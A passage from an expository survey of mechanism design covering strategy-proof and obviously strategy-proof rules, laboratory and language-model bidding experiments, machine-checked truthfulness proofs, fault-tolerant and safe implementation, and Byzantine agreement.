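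The proof assumes that the agent cares only about the outcome's value to itself minus its own payment, and that it finds its best report. A spiteful C could report 5.9 for the southern route instead of 5. The middle route would still win and C would still pay nothing, but A's payment would rise from 5 to 5.9. The designer also can't simply hand the payments back to the farmers. If they shared the money equally, C would get a third of whatever A pays, so even a selfish C would gain from the same lie.

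Agents can also gain by lying together. If B and C both report 100 for the southern route, it wins, and neither pays because neither report alone changes the decision. B gains 9 instead of 3, and C gains 5 instead of 4.

### Decisions without money

The designer often can't use payments, for example when citizens vote. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this leaves her few options. Suppose at least three outcomes can win, agents may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance. Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy for everyone only if the rule always picks the favourite of one particular agent, called a dictator.

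Suppose five voters each name one route, with ties going to the northern route. Two name the northern route, two the middle one and one the southern one, so the northern route wins. If the voter who named the southern route prefers the middle route to the northern one, she would have done better to name the middle route. The theorem implies that every other rule without a dictator also sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences.

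The theorem did not apply to the farmers because the designer knew one thing about their preferences, that each would rather pay less. She can also avoid the theorem without using money if she knows enough about the possible rankings. Suppose three households at kilometres 0, 4 and 11 of a straight road must decide where to dig a well, and each wants it as near as possible. If the designer uses the average of the reported positions, the well goes to kilometre 5, and the last household can move it to kilometre 11 by claiming to live at kilometre 29. If she uses the middle position, the well goes to kilometre 4. The last household can then move the well only by claiming to live below kilometre 4, which takes the well further away.

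### When agents know things about each other's values

In the drain example, the farmers each knew what the routes were worth to them, but the two firms bidding for the oil field each know something that affects what the field is worth to the other. Suppose each firm's test drilling yields a number, its signal, and the field is worth a firm's own signal plus half the other's. The designer gives the field to the firm with the higher report, at a price of 1.5 times the lower report. If both are honest, a firm with signal s that beats a firm with signal t gains (s + t/2) − 1.5t = s − t. This is positive exactly when its signal is higher, so honesty is an ex post equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would want to change its report after learning the other's signal.

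Honest reporting isn't a dominant strategy, though. If the first firm honestly reports a signal of 6 and the second firm reports 5 when its signal is 2, the first firm wins and pays 7.5 for a field worth 7.

Ex post equilibrium is the natural target here because of Bergemann and Morris's result on robust mechanism design, mentioned earlier. The argument is short when the designer wants one outcome for each combination of types. If honesty must be best under all beliefs, it must be best for a firm that is certain the rival's signal is 2, for one that is certain it is 3, and so on for every possible signal. Together, these conditions define ex post incentive compatibility. Conversely, a report that is best against each possible signal is also best on average, whatever probabilities the firm assigns to the signals.

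The argument can fail when the designer accepts several outcomes for the same types, because she can then let the choice among them depend on the firms' beliefs. Even when it holds, it covers only beliefs about signals, so it doesn't protect against a firm that has a signal of 2 and reports 5.

### Whether people find the dominant strategy

An agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict what the others will do, but it still has to recognise that the strategy is dominant. Economists can test whether people recognise this by telling each laboratory subject what a fictitious prize is worth to them and paying the winner that value minus the price.

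*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes a 1987 experiment in which John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin assigned some subjects to sealed second-price auctions and others to ascending auctions, where the price rises until only one bidder is left. Each group played its format 30 times. Choosing when to quit has the same consequences as choosing a sealed bid, so in theory the price should always equal the second-highest value in both formats. It did in 76 percent of the ascending auctions, but in no more than 20 percent of the sealed ones. Subjects soon learned to bid honestly in the ascending auction, while the mistakes in the sealed auction persisted to the end.

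Most of these mistakes were bids that were too high. In a 1993 experiment by Kagel and Levin, 67 percent of second-price bids were above the bidder's value, 27 percent equalled it and 6 percent were below. Bidders may be slow to learn from this error because it seldom costs them anything. An agent with value 7 who bids 8 loses money only if the highest rival bid falls between 7 and 8.

People also misreport when much more is at stake. In the system that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals, honest ranking is the best choice for almost all applicants, and applicants are told this. According to Li, 17 percent of applicants in one survey still said they had ranked dishonestly. In Hungary and Israel, some students ranked a degree course without a scholarship above the same course with one.

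### Obviously strategy-proof rules

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) proposed an explanation for the difference between the two auctions. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where an agent could first depart from it, the worst possible result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent always has an obviously dominant strategy.

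The ascending auction passes this test. Suppose an agent with value 7 plans to quit when the price reaches 7.

- At a price of 5, the worst result of keeping to the plan is a gain of zero. Quitting now also gives zero.
- At a price of 8, quitting gives zero. The best result of staying is to win at a loss.

In the sealed auction, the same agent has to compare a bid of 7 with, for example, a bid of 9. The worst result of bidding 7 is losing the painting and gaining nothing, while the best result of bidding 9 is winning it at a price of zero and gaining 7. To see that 7 is still the better bid, the agent has to go through the possible rival bids one at a time and notice that whenever a bid of 9 wins at a price below 7, a bid of 7 wins at the same price.

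Li proved that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that an agent can recognise as dominant without making such comparisons. The agent only needs to know what it may be asked, what it can answer and which results can follow each answer. The American communications regulator made use of this when it bought back broadcasting rights from television stations in an auction that ended in 2017. Software had to work out which stations could share a channel without interference, a problem with up to 2.7 million constraints. But each station only received a series of falling offers and could refuse at any time. It didn't need to understand the software to see that it should accept offers above the value of its rights and refuse the rest.

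In Li's laboratory experiment, subjects played three pairs of mechanisms. Both mechanisms in a pair had dominant strategies and led to the same outcomes if everyone followed them, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. Subjects played the dominant strategy significantly more often in the obviously strategy-proof version of every pair, and the difference remained after five rounds with feedback. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, report that about 50 percent of bids in Li's sealed auctions were honest and about 40 percent were above the bidder's value. From the published results of several experiments, they estimate that bids differ from the honest bid by an average of 9.3 percent in a sealed auction, 5.8 percent in an ascending auction that hides rivals' exits, and 3.5 percent in one that shows them.

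Obvious strategy-proofness also protects against some collusion. Li showed that no group of agents in such a mechanism can all gain by departing from honest play, unless they pay each other on the side. Farmers B and C could both gain by exaggerating, with no side payment, so no way of arranging the questions can make the drain rule obviously strategy-proof when farmers may report such values. The designer has to choose between the best route for the group and a rule that makes honesty the obvious best choice.

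The explanation is still in dispute. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, argues that the ascending auction also helps because bidders face a simpler decision, whether to stay for one more step. If an agent values the item at $3.50 and may bid only whole dollars, bids of $3 and $4 give different results only when the highest rival bid is $3. Winning at that price is worth $0.50 to the agent, so $4 is the better bid. Similar comparisons lead from any other bid to $4, one step at a time.

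An experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch helps separate these explanations. They added an auction in which subjects submit a sealed bid and then watch a rising price until it reaches their bid. This format isn't obviously strategy-proof, since subjects commit to their bids at the start. By Zhang's account, it still closed about half of the gap in mistakes between the sealed auction and the ascending auction with visible exits. Letting subjects decide as the price rose closed another 12 percent of the gap, which was not statistically significant, and showing them when rivals quit closed almost 40 percent. Watching the price may have helped by giving subjects better feedback, which would support neither theory.

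An obviously dominant strategy can be hard to find. In chess, if White has a winning strategy, it is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win and no other move can lead to anything better, but nobody knows what that strategy is. Li's definition removes the need to consider the opponents' moves case by case, but it assumes that the agent can work out its own moves.

### Language models as bidders

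The same test can be run on artificial agents. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four language models bid in groups of three for an item worth between 0 and 49 dollars to each bidder. They ran a sealed second-price auction and an ascending one that did not reveal when rivals had left. The table gives the average difference, in dollars, between a model's bid and the item's value to that model.

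| Model | Sealed auction | Ascending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four bid more honestly in the ascending auction than in the sealed one, as people do. But in the sealed auction they bid too little on average, whereas people mostly bid too much, so a designer who corrected for the human mistake would make things worse with these bidders.

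Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made enough mistakes to study, and report that more capable models already bid almost honestly. In Shah and colleagues' sealed second-price auctions, the average error was 0.2 percent for GPT-5-mini, a model that works through a problem before answering, and 55 percent for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. These results come from simple auctions with clearly stated values and an instruction to maximise profit, so they provide little evidence about what a model with other aims would do.

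Zhu and colleagues also tried changing the instructions while keeping the sealed format. Setting out the possible payoffs case by case roughly halved the errors. In a separate experiment on assigning students to schools, prompts to think about the other participants' beliefs made the choices worse overall. The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and when new instructions improved the bids, the understanding expressed in these plans didn't improve as much. A designer who wants to know whether a format works should therefore measure the bids.

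### Agents that do not optimise

*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) examines whether agents' mistakes let a designer achieve things that are impossible with perfectly rational agents. The agents it considers respond sensibly to what they expect others to do, but those expectations may be wrong.

Suppose a seller and a buyer each have a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both name a price, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If each expects the other to name a price at random, a buyer with value v does best to offer 2v/3, and a seller with value c does best to ask for 2c/3 + 1/3. They then trade only when v is at least c + ½.

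This result isn't incentive compatible in the usual sense. A buyer with a value of 0.5 almost never trades, and would do better with the outcome meant for a buyer with a value of 0.75, who trades a quarter of the time at prices between 0.42 and 0.50. The buyer doesn't notice because it is wrong about how the seller behaves. The designer therefore gets a result she couldn't get from agents who predict each other correctly.

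But the designer has to know exactly how wrong the traders are about each other. Take a buyer with value 0.5 and a seller with value 0.1. If each expects the other to name a random price, the buyer offers 0.33, the seller asks for 0.40 and they don't trade. If each instead expects the other to reason that way, the buyer offers 0.44, the seller asks for 0.29 and they trade. The same mechanism gives different outcomes for the same values, depending on what the traders expect.

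Rubbini shows that this problem is general. Suppose the designer wants a single outcome for each combination of types, under every pattern of play that her theory of behaviour allows. Incentive compatibility is then still necessary if, for each type, the theory allows at least one pattern in which that type wouldn't gain by acting like another. Several theories of limited reasoning meet this condition, but some don't, including the one mentioned earlier in which agents read too little into each other's actions. The requirement also becomes weaker if the designer will accept more than one outcome. Where neither exception applies, classic limits hold even when agents misjudge each other. For example, no bargaining procedure can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens.

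These agents still rank outcomes consistently, but people don't always. A farmer might pick the middle route when the only alternative is the northern one, but pick the northern route when the southern one is also available. No fixed ranking can produce both choices. De Clippel (2012), in *Behavioral Implementation*, studied what a designer can achieve when participants know each other's characteristics and she knows, or can't rule out, that they choose this way. Korpela (2012) studied the same question in *Implementation without rationality assumptions*.

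A designer can still work with such agents by treating the outcomes each agent can reach, given what the others send, as a menu from which the agent chooses by sending a message. If the designer knows what the agent picks from each menu, she can predict the result, whether or not the agent's choices follow a ranking. But the revelation principle can fail, because removing an unused option may change the choice, as when the farmer loses the southern route and switches from the northern route to the middle one.

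The principle also doesn't establish which mechanism does better when agents miss a profitable lie. Suppose a museum wants to charge adults €10 and students €5 but can't check who is a student. If everyone lies when it saves them money, the museum might as well charge everyone €5, which gives nobody a reason to lie. But if it keeps the two prices and asks visitors which one applies, it still collects €5 from adults who lie and gets €10 from honest ones. This manipulable rule therefore earns more than the single price if any adult is honest, and the same if none are.

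Othman and Sandholm (2009), in *Better with Byzantine*, asked when a designer can count on such an advantage. They looked for manipulable mechanisms that no truthful mechanism beats when all agents are fully rational, and that do better than any truthful one if any agent is irrational in any way. The museum's two prices fail the second condition, because a student who ticks the wrong box is asked for €10 and may go home. Othman and Sandholm found some mechanisms that meet both conditions, but most of their results show limits on what is possible. A designer can sometimes benefit from mistakes she knows to expect, but a truthful rule is usually hard to improve on when she doesn't know which mistakes agents will make.

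### Checking the rules instead of the player

An agent that can't work out its best strategy may have to trust the designer's advice, and designers have been wrong. As Li recounts, the organisers of the American medical match once told applicants that honest ranking was in their interest when it wasn't, and Google made a similar claim about its advertising auctions. School officials in Denver and New Orleans correctly advised parents to list schools in their true order of preference, but few of the parents researchers interviewed trusted this advice.

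Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, suggest giving participants a proof that honest reporting is their best choice, which they can check on their own computers. They write the mechanism as a program that calculates one agent's gain, then compare two runs of it. The agent's true type and the others' behaviour are the same in both runs, but the agent reports honestly in the first and reports anything it likes in the second. If the gain in the first run is always at least as large, honesty is the best choice.

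Barthe and colleagues produced the first such machine-checked proof for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule. They needed it for a more complicated mechanism, in which honesty is best on average when the other agents are honest too. Automatic tools proved all but three of the steps for that mechanism, and the researchers proved the other three using software that needs human guidance. The designer has to do this work only once. A participant can then run the checker without understanding the proof, although it has to trust the checker.

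*Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (Brânzei and Procaccia, 2014) limits the designer to rules that are easy to check. For the problem of the well on the road, the rule is written as a decision tree. Each branch compares two reported positions, and each end point gives the well's location as a weighted average of the reports. To check whether lying can help, a computer takes every pair of end points and looks for an agent that could benefit by moving the result from one to the other. Each check is a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly, so the total time is manageable if the tree is not too large.

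Choosing the middle position minimises the total distance to the well, but with many households the tree for this rule becomes too large to check. If the tree must stay manageable and the rule can't use chance, the best truthful rule can give a total distance roughly n/log n times the minimum for n households. If the designer may use chance, she can keep the tree small enough to check and get within any chosen percentage of the minimum on average. Honesty remains the best choice whatever the random draw.

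A proof about a mechanism covers only its published rules, which the designer may not follow. A bidder who sees only its own bid and the result could not detect the fake bid that Vickrey worried about. Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, asked which auctions give the auctioneer no reason to cheat in ways that no single bidder would notice. They considered auctions that maximise revenue when only winners pay and the bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same distribution. The first-price auction is the only one with a single round of sealed bids that qualifies, since the winner knows what it bid and pays exactly that. If honesty must also be a dominant strategy, only the ascending auction qualifies. An auctioneer who lets the price keep rising after the last rival has left may get more money, but the remaining bidder may quit, leaving her with no sale.

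## Tolerating a few participants who may do anything

In the drain example, farmer B's mistaken report of 100 sent the drain along the southern route, although honesty was the best choice for all three farmers. Rules that reward honesty can't help with an agent that doesn't respond to the reward. If the designer expects only a few such agents, she can look for a rule under which a few bad reports can't change the outcome very much.

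Suppose five surveyors report the depth of a lake in metres. Four are honest but have imperfect instruments, and they report 3, 4, 5 and 6. The fifth may report anything. If the designer takes the mean, the fifth surveyor can move it to any value. A report of 482, for example, makes the mean 100. If she takes the median, the middle report when all five are sorted, the result stays between 4 and 5. The median is 4 if the fifth report is below 4, 5 if the fifth report is above 5, and equal to the fifth report otherwise.

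Two faulty surveyors out of five could move the median further, but not beyond the lowest or highest honest report. Three could move it anywhere. A cleverer rule wouldn't remove this limit. Suppose four surveyors with perfect instruments report 4, 4, 9 and 9, and up to two of them may be faulty. The depth is 4 if the second pair is faulty and 9 if the first pair is, and the designer sees the same four numbers either way. She needs more than half of the surveyors to be honest, unless she can test the answers. She could test the matrix products, so one correct answer out of ten was enough.

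The surveyors have no stake in the result, but agents that do may behave differently once they suspect that some of the others are faulty. The designer therefore also has to consider how incentives affect the agents that still respond to them.

### Equilibrium when some players may be faulty

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, studied both problems together. A player is faulty if it fails to act on its own preferences, for whatever reason. The designer and the non-faulty players know that at most k of the n players are faulty, but not which ones, exactly how many, or what they will do. The non-faulty players also know everyone's preferences, but the designer doesn't.

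This description covers both malice and mistakes. It also covers people who care about something the mechanism doesn't offer. Eliaz's example is the Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon. Many Arab citizens preferred Barak but stayed at home to punish him, which made no sense as a choice between the two candidates.

Eliaz then defines an equilibrium that survives such players. Let h be the outcome rule and let m* be a list of prescribed messages, one for each player. The list is a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if, for every player i, every group M of at most k other players, everything z that the group might send, and every alternative message mᵢ,

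h(mᵢ*, r*, z) is at least as good for i as h(mᵢ, r*, z),

where r* stands for the prescribed messages of the players outside M other than i. In other words, each player does best to follow the prescription whichever k players ignore it and whatever they do instead. If k = 0, the group M is empty and this is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. If k = n − 1, M may contain all the other players, so the prescribed message must be a dominant strategy.

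Intermediate values of k give requirements of intermediate strength. Suppose five colleagues each choose to come to the office on Monday or Tuesday, and each wants to meet as many of the others as possible. The plan is for everyone to come on Monday. If two come on Tuesday instead, each of the other three still meets two people on Monday and would meet no more on Tuesday. If three come on Tuesday, each of the other two meets one person on Monday but would meet three on Tuesday, and so would prefer Tuesday if they knew this. The plan is therefore fault-tolerant for k up to 2 but not for k = 3.

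The definition excludes the equilibrium of the second-price auction described earlier, in which the agent with value 7 bids 20 and the other two bid zero. If one of the others might bid 15 by mistake, the agent with value 7 would do better to bid 7.

But a robust equilibrium doesn't guarantee a robust outcome. Honest bidding in the second-price auction is fault-tolerant for every k, because it is a dominant strategy, and yet a single faulty agent can take the painting by bidding more than anyone's value. Eliaz therefore places two requirements on a mechanism, which must hold for every combination of preferences:

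1. The outcomes of its k-fault-tolerant equilibria are exactly the outcomes the designer wants.
2. If up to k players depart from such an equilibrium in any way, the outcome is still one that she wants.

### What a designer can achieve with faulty players

Maskin's work on Nash equilibrium had already identified a condition, called monotonicity, that the designer's goal must satisfy. Suppose she wants outcome c when preferences are p but not when they are p′. Then some player must find c at least as good as some outcome b under p, but prefer b to c under p′. This player has a reason to object if everyone pretends that preferences are p when they are really p′.

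When some players may be faulty, a single objection proves nothing, because the objector may be one of them. Eliaz's k-monotonicity therefore requires a group of at least k + 1 players who all find c at least as good as b under p, and at least one of whom prefers b to c under p′.

This rules out some reasonable goals. Suppose three friends planning a trip accept any destination that is somebody's favourite. The first likes the beach best, then the mountains, then the city. The other two like the mountains best, then the beach, then the city. If the first friend adopts the others' ranking, the beach is no longer acceptable. But the other two never preferred the beach to the mountains, so no second person can support the objection, and the goal fails the condition for k = 1.

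The other condition is no veto power, which means that any outcome at least n − 1 players like best must be among those the designer wants. Eliaz proved that a mechanism exists for any goal that meets both conditions, provided there are at least three players and k < n/2 − 1. Under this bound, tolerating one faulty player takes at least five players, tolerating two takes at least seven, and a group of 100 can tolerate up to 48.

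In the mechanism he uses for the proof, each player reports a list of everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number.

- If at least n − k players agree on a list and on an outcome that the designer would want given that list, she chooses that outcome.
- If exactly n − k − 1 players agree in this way, she still chooses their outcome, unless the other k + 1 all agree on a different report whose outcome, according to the majority's list, none of them would like better. In that case she chooses the minority's outcome.
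- Otherwise, the player who named the highest number gets the outcome it reported.

Under the first rule, k faulty players can't upset an agreement among the rest. The second deals with agreements on a false list. Any k + 1 objectors include at least one sound player, who would gain nothing by objecting if the majority's list is true. If the list is false and leads to an outcome the designer doesn't want, k-monotonicity ensures that some player would gain by joining an objection. The third rule makes other disagreements unstable, since a dissatisfied player can always name a higher number. The bound on k ensures that n − k − 1 is larger than k + 1, so the designer can tell the majority from the objectors.

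A contest over who can name the highest number would be impractical to run, but Eliaz also gives simpler mechanisms for particular problems. One of them allocates a single object, such as a flat that a housing office wants to give to the neediest of five applicants. The applicants know who that is, but the office doesn't. Each applicant would most like to have the flat. Failing that, each wants it to go to the neediest person, and would rather it stay empty than go to anyone else.

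If at most one applicant is faulty, the office can ask each of them to name a person.

- If at least four name the same person, that person gets the flat.
- If exactly three name the same person, that person still gets the flat, unless the other two agree on someone outside their pair, who then gets it.
- Otherwise the flat stays empty, except in one case. Applicants also list their supporters, and a large enough group that agrees on one of its own members can win the flat for that member. This gives somebody a reason to depart from any such disagreement.

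Suppose Ana needs the flat most and everyone names her. If one faulty applicant names somebody else, Ana still has four votes and gets the flat. A second applicant who joined the faulty one could only send the flat to a third person who needs it less than Ana, and the second applicant would like that outcome less. Naming Ana is therefore a 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium, and it meets both requirements.

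Now suppose everyone names Ben, who needs the flat less. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because one applicant naming Ana alone would not change the outcome. It is not a 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium, because if one of the three remaining applicants named Ana, another of them would gain by naming her too. If all the applicants are sure that none of them is faulty, they can get stuck naming Ben. Eliaz acknowledges this problem, but argues that players can keep up such an equilibrium only if they know what the others expect the faulty players to do, whereas naming Ana requires no such predictions. He also accepts the objection that this defence treats some beliefs about faulty players as more reasonable than others.

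The example also shows that rules designed for k faults can fail if participants know there are fewer. The rules work even if nobody is faulty, as long as the applicants think one of them might be. If they know that nobody is, only the Nash condition applies, and the flat may go to Ben. Eliaz left open whether some mechanism could work for k faults and for every smaller number.

### Accepting a second-best outcome

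Eliaz requires the designer to get an outcome she wants even when k players are faulty. *Safe implementation* (Gavan and Penta, 2025) relaxes this requirement. In each state θ, which determines everyone's preferences, the designer wants an outcome in the set F(θ) but can accept one in the set A(θ) if some players are faulty. The rule that assigns A(θ) to each state is called the acceptability correspondence. A(θ) always includes F(θ), and might also include, for example, every outcome that gives her at least a certain level of welfare.

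A mechanism achieves (A, k)-safe implementation if, in every state θ,

- the outcomes of its Nash equilibria are exactly those in F(θ), and
- the outcome is still in A(θ) after any departure from such an equilibrium by up to k players.

The second requirement restricts the designer's punishments, because a punishment is an outcome that follows a departure. Gavan and Penta illustrate this with three firms that each have a monopoly in their own country. A competition authority can keep the monopolies (a), open the markets to competition (b), or let the heavily indebted third firm go bankrupt (c). If the third firm goes bankrupt, the other two split its market and pay off its debt. The firms know whether demand in the third country is low, medium or high, but the authority doesn't. The authority wants to keep the monopolies when demand is low and have competition otherwise.

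When demand is high, all three firms prefer the monopolies to competition, so they would like to behave exactly as they do when demand is low. To prevent this, the authority has to let one of them gain by behaving differently. Competition therefore can't be the reward, which leaves only the bankruptcy. But the firm could then also cause the bankruptcy when demand is low. If the authority considers a bankruptcy unacceptable at low demand, perhaps for lack of political support, it has to keep the monopolies at high demand too.

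The general condition behind this example is comonotonicity. Suppose the designer wants a single outcome f(θ) in each state, and consider two states θ and θ′. The condition applies if every outcome in A(θ) that a player finds no better than f(θ) in state θ is also no better for that player in state θ′, and this is true of all players. It then requires two things:

- f(θ′) must be the same as f(θ).
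- Everything acceptable in θ must also be acceptable in θ′.

Maskin's monotonicity compares f(θ) with all outcomes, but comonotonicity ignores unacceptable ones, so the bankruptcy doesn't count at low demand. The first part is always necessary, and the second is necessary if the designer makes the acceptable sets as small as she can. With at least three players, the two parts and a stricter version of no veto power are together sufficient for any k below n/2.

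If the designer accepts only f(θ), she can't make the outcome depend on the state. No single departure from the equilibrium in state θ may change the outcome, so nobody can gain by departing in any other state either. The same messages are therefore a Nash equilibrium in every state and always lead to the same outcome, as happened when everyone named Ben. Eliaz can tolerate faults and still let the outcome depend on the state because his definition of equilibrium excludes that case.

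It helps a great deal if the designer can accept some outcomes other than the target. Gavan and Penta show that she can give a flat to the neediest applicant while tolerating any number of departures k below n/2, provided she can accept leaving it empty and, in each state, giving it to at least one other person. In some two-good economies, she can keep the outcome as close as she likes to the target even after k departures. This requires that each agent's possible types can be ranked by how much of one good they would give up for the other, and that the target isn't at the edge of what is feasible.

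Flexibility doesn't help if the designer must allow for every combination of rankings. Suppose she wants to guarantee that nobody receives their least preferred outcome. With three agents and three outcomes, a, b and c, the first agent may like a least, the second b and the third c. Every outcome is then someone's least preferred, so no mechanism can meet the guarantee, however the agents behave. The same problem arises whenever there are at least as many agents as outcomes.

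A second impossibility concerns Nash equilibrium when every combination of rankings is possible and the designer chooses each outcome in some state. Suppose outcome x is unacceptable in state θ, where she chooses z. Take a state in which everyone likes x best and z second best. Since x isn't in A(θ), nobody prefers any acceptable outcome to z, so comonotonicity requires her to choose z. But she chooses x in some other state, and everyone now likes it best, so comonotonicity also requires her to choose x. She can't choose both, so every outcome must be acceptable in every state, and the safety requirement excludes nothing. With three or more outcomes, the only such rules she can implement are dictatorial, and a faulty dictator can choose any outcome.

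Gavan and Penta's approach is simpler than Eliaz's when k changes, because a mechanism that is safe against k departures is also safe against fewer. But Gavan and Penta assume only a Nash equilibrium, so a player who expects someone else to make a mistake may have a reason to depart too, and these departures also count towards k. In Eliaz's equilibrium, the sound players have no reason to depart when others do.

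### Colluders and players with unknown aims

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) also covers players who could gain by deviating together, which the results so far do not. It allows for up to k players who collude to get more of what they are known to want, and up to t others who may want anything. So k now counts colluders, and t counts the players who may do anything.

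*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) defines an equilibrium as (k, t)-robust if it meets two conditions.

- Immunity: up to t players, even if they work together, can do nothing that leaves any other player worse off than in the equilibrium.
- Resilience: whatever those t players do, no coalition of up to k others can depart in a way that benefits all its members, even if the t players help and everyone involved shares their private information.

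The 2006 paper uses a stricter version of resilience, in which no member of the coalition can benefit from a departure. This covers cases where one player controls the others, for example by hijacking their computers.

A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust, but even an equilibrium in dominant strategies can fail these conditions. In the second-price auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, the third agent can cut the winner's gain from 3 to 1 by bidding 9, so honest bidding isn't immune to even one player who behaves arbitrarily. Honest bidding also fails the stricter version of resilience for k = 2, because the first agent gains if the second agrees to bid zero.

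The main application in the 2006 paper is secret sharing. Suppose three companies each hold part of a secret number, and nobody can work it out without all three parts. Each company values learning the number at 1 if everyone learns it and at up to 3 if some of the others don't. If they all agree to send their parts at the same time, a company that sends nothing still receives the other two parts, so it learns the number alone and gains 3 instead of 1.

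Abraham and colleagues solve this with a trusted mediator and a random number of rounds. In each round, the mediator gives the companies parts of the real secret with probability α, and otherwise parts of a fake that they can recognise only after combining the parts. The companies then exchange their parts. If one of them withholds its part, the procedure stops for good. A company that withholds gets at most 3 with probability α and otherwise nothing, while a company that cooperates eventually gets 1. Withholding is therefore not worthwhile if α is at most 1/3, which means the procedure takes at least three rounds on average. Two companies that act together can't do better either.

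This procedure resists collusion, but a single company that wants to cause trouble can leave everyone without the secret by refusing to cooperate. Tolerating players who may do anything, as well as collusion, requires more participants.

### Replacing a trusted mediator by conversation

Many mechanisms need a trustworthy mediator, like the one in Myerson's bargaining example. Without one, the participants may be able to do its job by exchanging messages. They then have to agree on what everyone said, even though some of them may lie.

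*Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) describes a basic version of this problem, known as Byzantine agreement. Each of n soldiers initially prefers to attack or to retreat, and up to t of them may be traitors. The loyal soldiers must all reach the same decision. If there are no traitors and everyone has the same initial preference, the decision must match it.

If a traitor can only fall silent, t + 1 rounds of messages are enough. The soldiers first tell one another their preferences, and in each later round they pass on everything they have heard. At the end, a soldier attacks if it has heard that anyone wanted to attack. News that first reaches a soldier in the last round has passed through t + 1 different soldiers. Since at most t are traitors, at least one of them is loyal and has told everybody else, so all the loyal soldiers have the same information.

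A traitor who can lie defeats this procedure. In the last round, the traitor can tell one soldier, but not the others, that somebody wanted to attack, so that soldier attacks alone. With only three soldiers, no procedure can solve the problem. Suppose the second soldier tells the first to attack, while the third claims that the second told it to retreat. The first soldier can't know which is lying. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport showed in 1980 that, without signatures, agreement requires more than three times as many soldiers as traitors. With signed messages, the third soldier couldn't misreport what the second had said.

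Similar limits apply to replacing a mediator. The following table shows how many participants are needed when the mediator's plan is (k, t)-robust and participants can talk privately in pairs. Some rows require a punishment strategy, which makes everyone worse off than the original plan even if k + t players refuse to join. In the last three rows, a coalition may still gain by departing from the plan, but the designer can make this gain arbitrarily small.

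| Participants needed | What else is required | Minimum for k = 1, t = 1 | Minimum for k = 1, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | 7 | 19 |
| n > 2k + 3t | A punishment strategy and known preferences | 6 | 18 |
| n > 2k + 2t | A way to broadcast the same message to everyone | 5 | 13 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | 5 | 17 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a trusted system for verifying signatures | 3 | 7 |

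For each of the first four rows, Abraham and colleagues prove that the stated help isn't always enough with fewer participants, although it may be enough in particular games. They also show that when n is at most 3k + 3t, no fixed number of rounds is enough for every game. The threat of punishment has to deter participants from deviating, and it no longer does once they know that the conversation is about to end. The secret-sharing procedure avoids this problem by making the last round unpredictable.

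The last row allows almost every participant to behave arbitrarily, but instead of trusting a mediator, the participants must trust whoever certifies the signatures. Abraham and colleagues argue that this may still be more practical on the internet, where groups form and dissolve too quickly to find a mediator they all trust.

Similar problems arise when the agents' own computers carry out a mechanism, because a faulty agent can then falsify the calculation as well as its own report. Some mechanisms can still be made to tolerate faults, even if the designer only handles the payments.

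### Large groups

In a large group, a few faulty agents may do little harm even without special rules. Suppose 10,000 commuters choose between two roads, and each extra car adds at most 0.001 minutes to anyone's journey. If 100 of them choose at random, the time on either road changes by at most 0.1 minutes. A commuter whose choice was best before can therefore gain at most 0.2 minutes by switching. In general, if one agent's choice changes another's payoff by at most λ, then k faulty agents can make a Nash equilibrium strategy at most 2kλ worse than the best reply.

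A large group doesn't help if one agent can have a large effect. An absurdly high bid can win a painting whether there are two other bidders or 10,000.

### How many faults to allow for

Eliaz compares the designer to an engineer who tells her clients that her mechanism works only if fewer than n/2 − 1 of them make mistakes. The clients can then decide whether that is good enough. But they may find it hard to predict how many of them will make mistakes, and they can't always tell from the reports when too many have. If three of the five surveyors wrongly give the depth of the lake as 100, the median is 100 and the two honest surveyors look like the faulty ones.

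The risk depends on whether agents fail independently. Suppose the designer takes the median of nine surveyors' reports, which can tolerate four faulty ones, and each surveyor has a 10 percent chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that five or more surveyors are faulty is about 0.09 percent. If the faults come from a defect shared by all nine instruments, all nine surveyors fail at once 10 percent of the time, more than a hundred times as often. Adding more surveyors with the same instrument doesn't reduce this risk.

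Copies of one computer program may be in this position, because an input that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. An intruder who takes over one copy may be able to take over the rest in the same way. Agents that would otherwise fail separately may also coordinate through their outputs.

The designer can allow for shared faults by counting sources of failure instead of agents. If three suppliers each provide three of the nine reports, the median can tolerate the failure of any one supplier, but not of two. If one supplier provides five of the reports, the result is only as reliable as that supplier. The designer also has to know whether the suppliers buy their instruments from the same factory.

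## Paying for results when the agent's options are unknown

A surveyor with a good instrument may still report the wrong depth, because guessing from the shore is easier than taking a boat out. To prevent this, the designer has to make the trip worthwhile for the surveyor, even though she can't see whether it happened.

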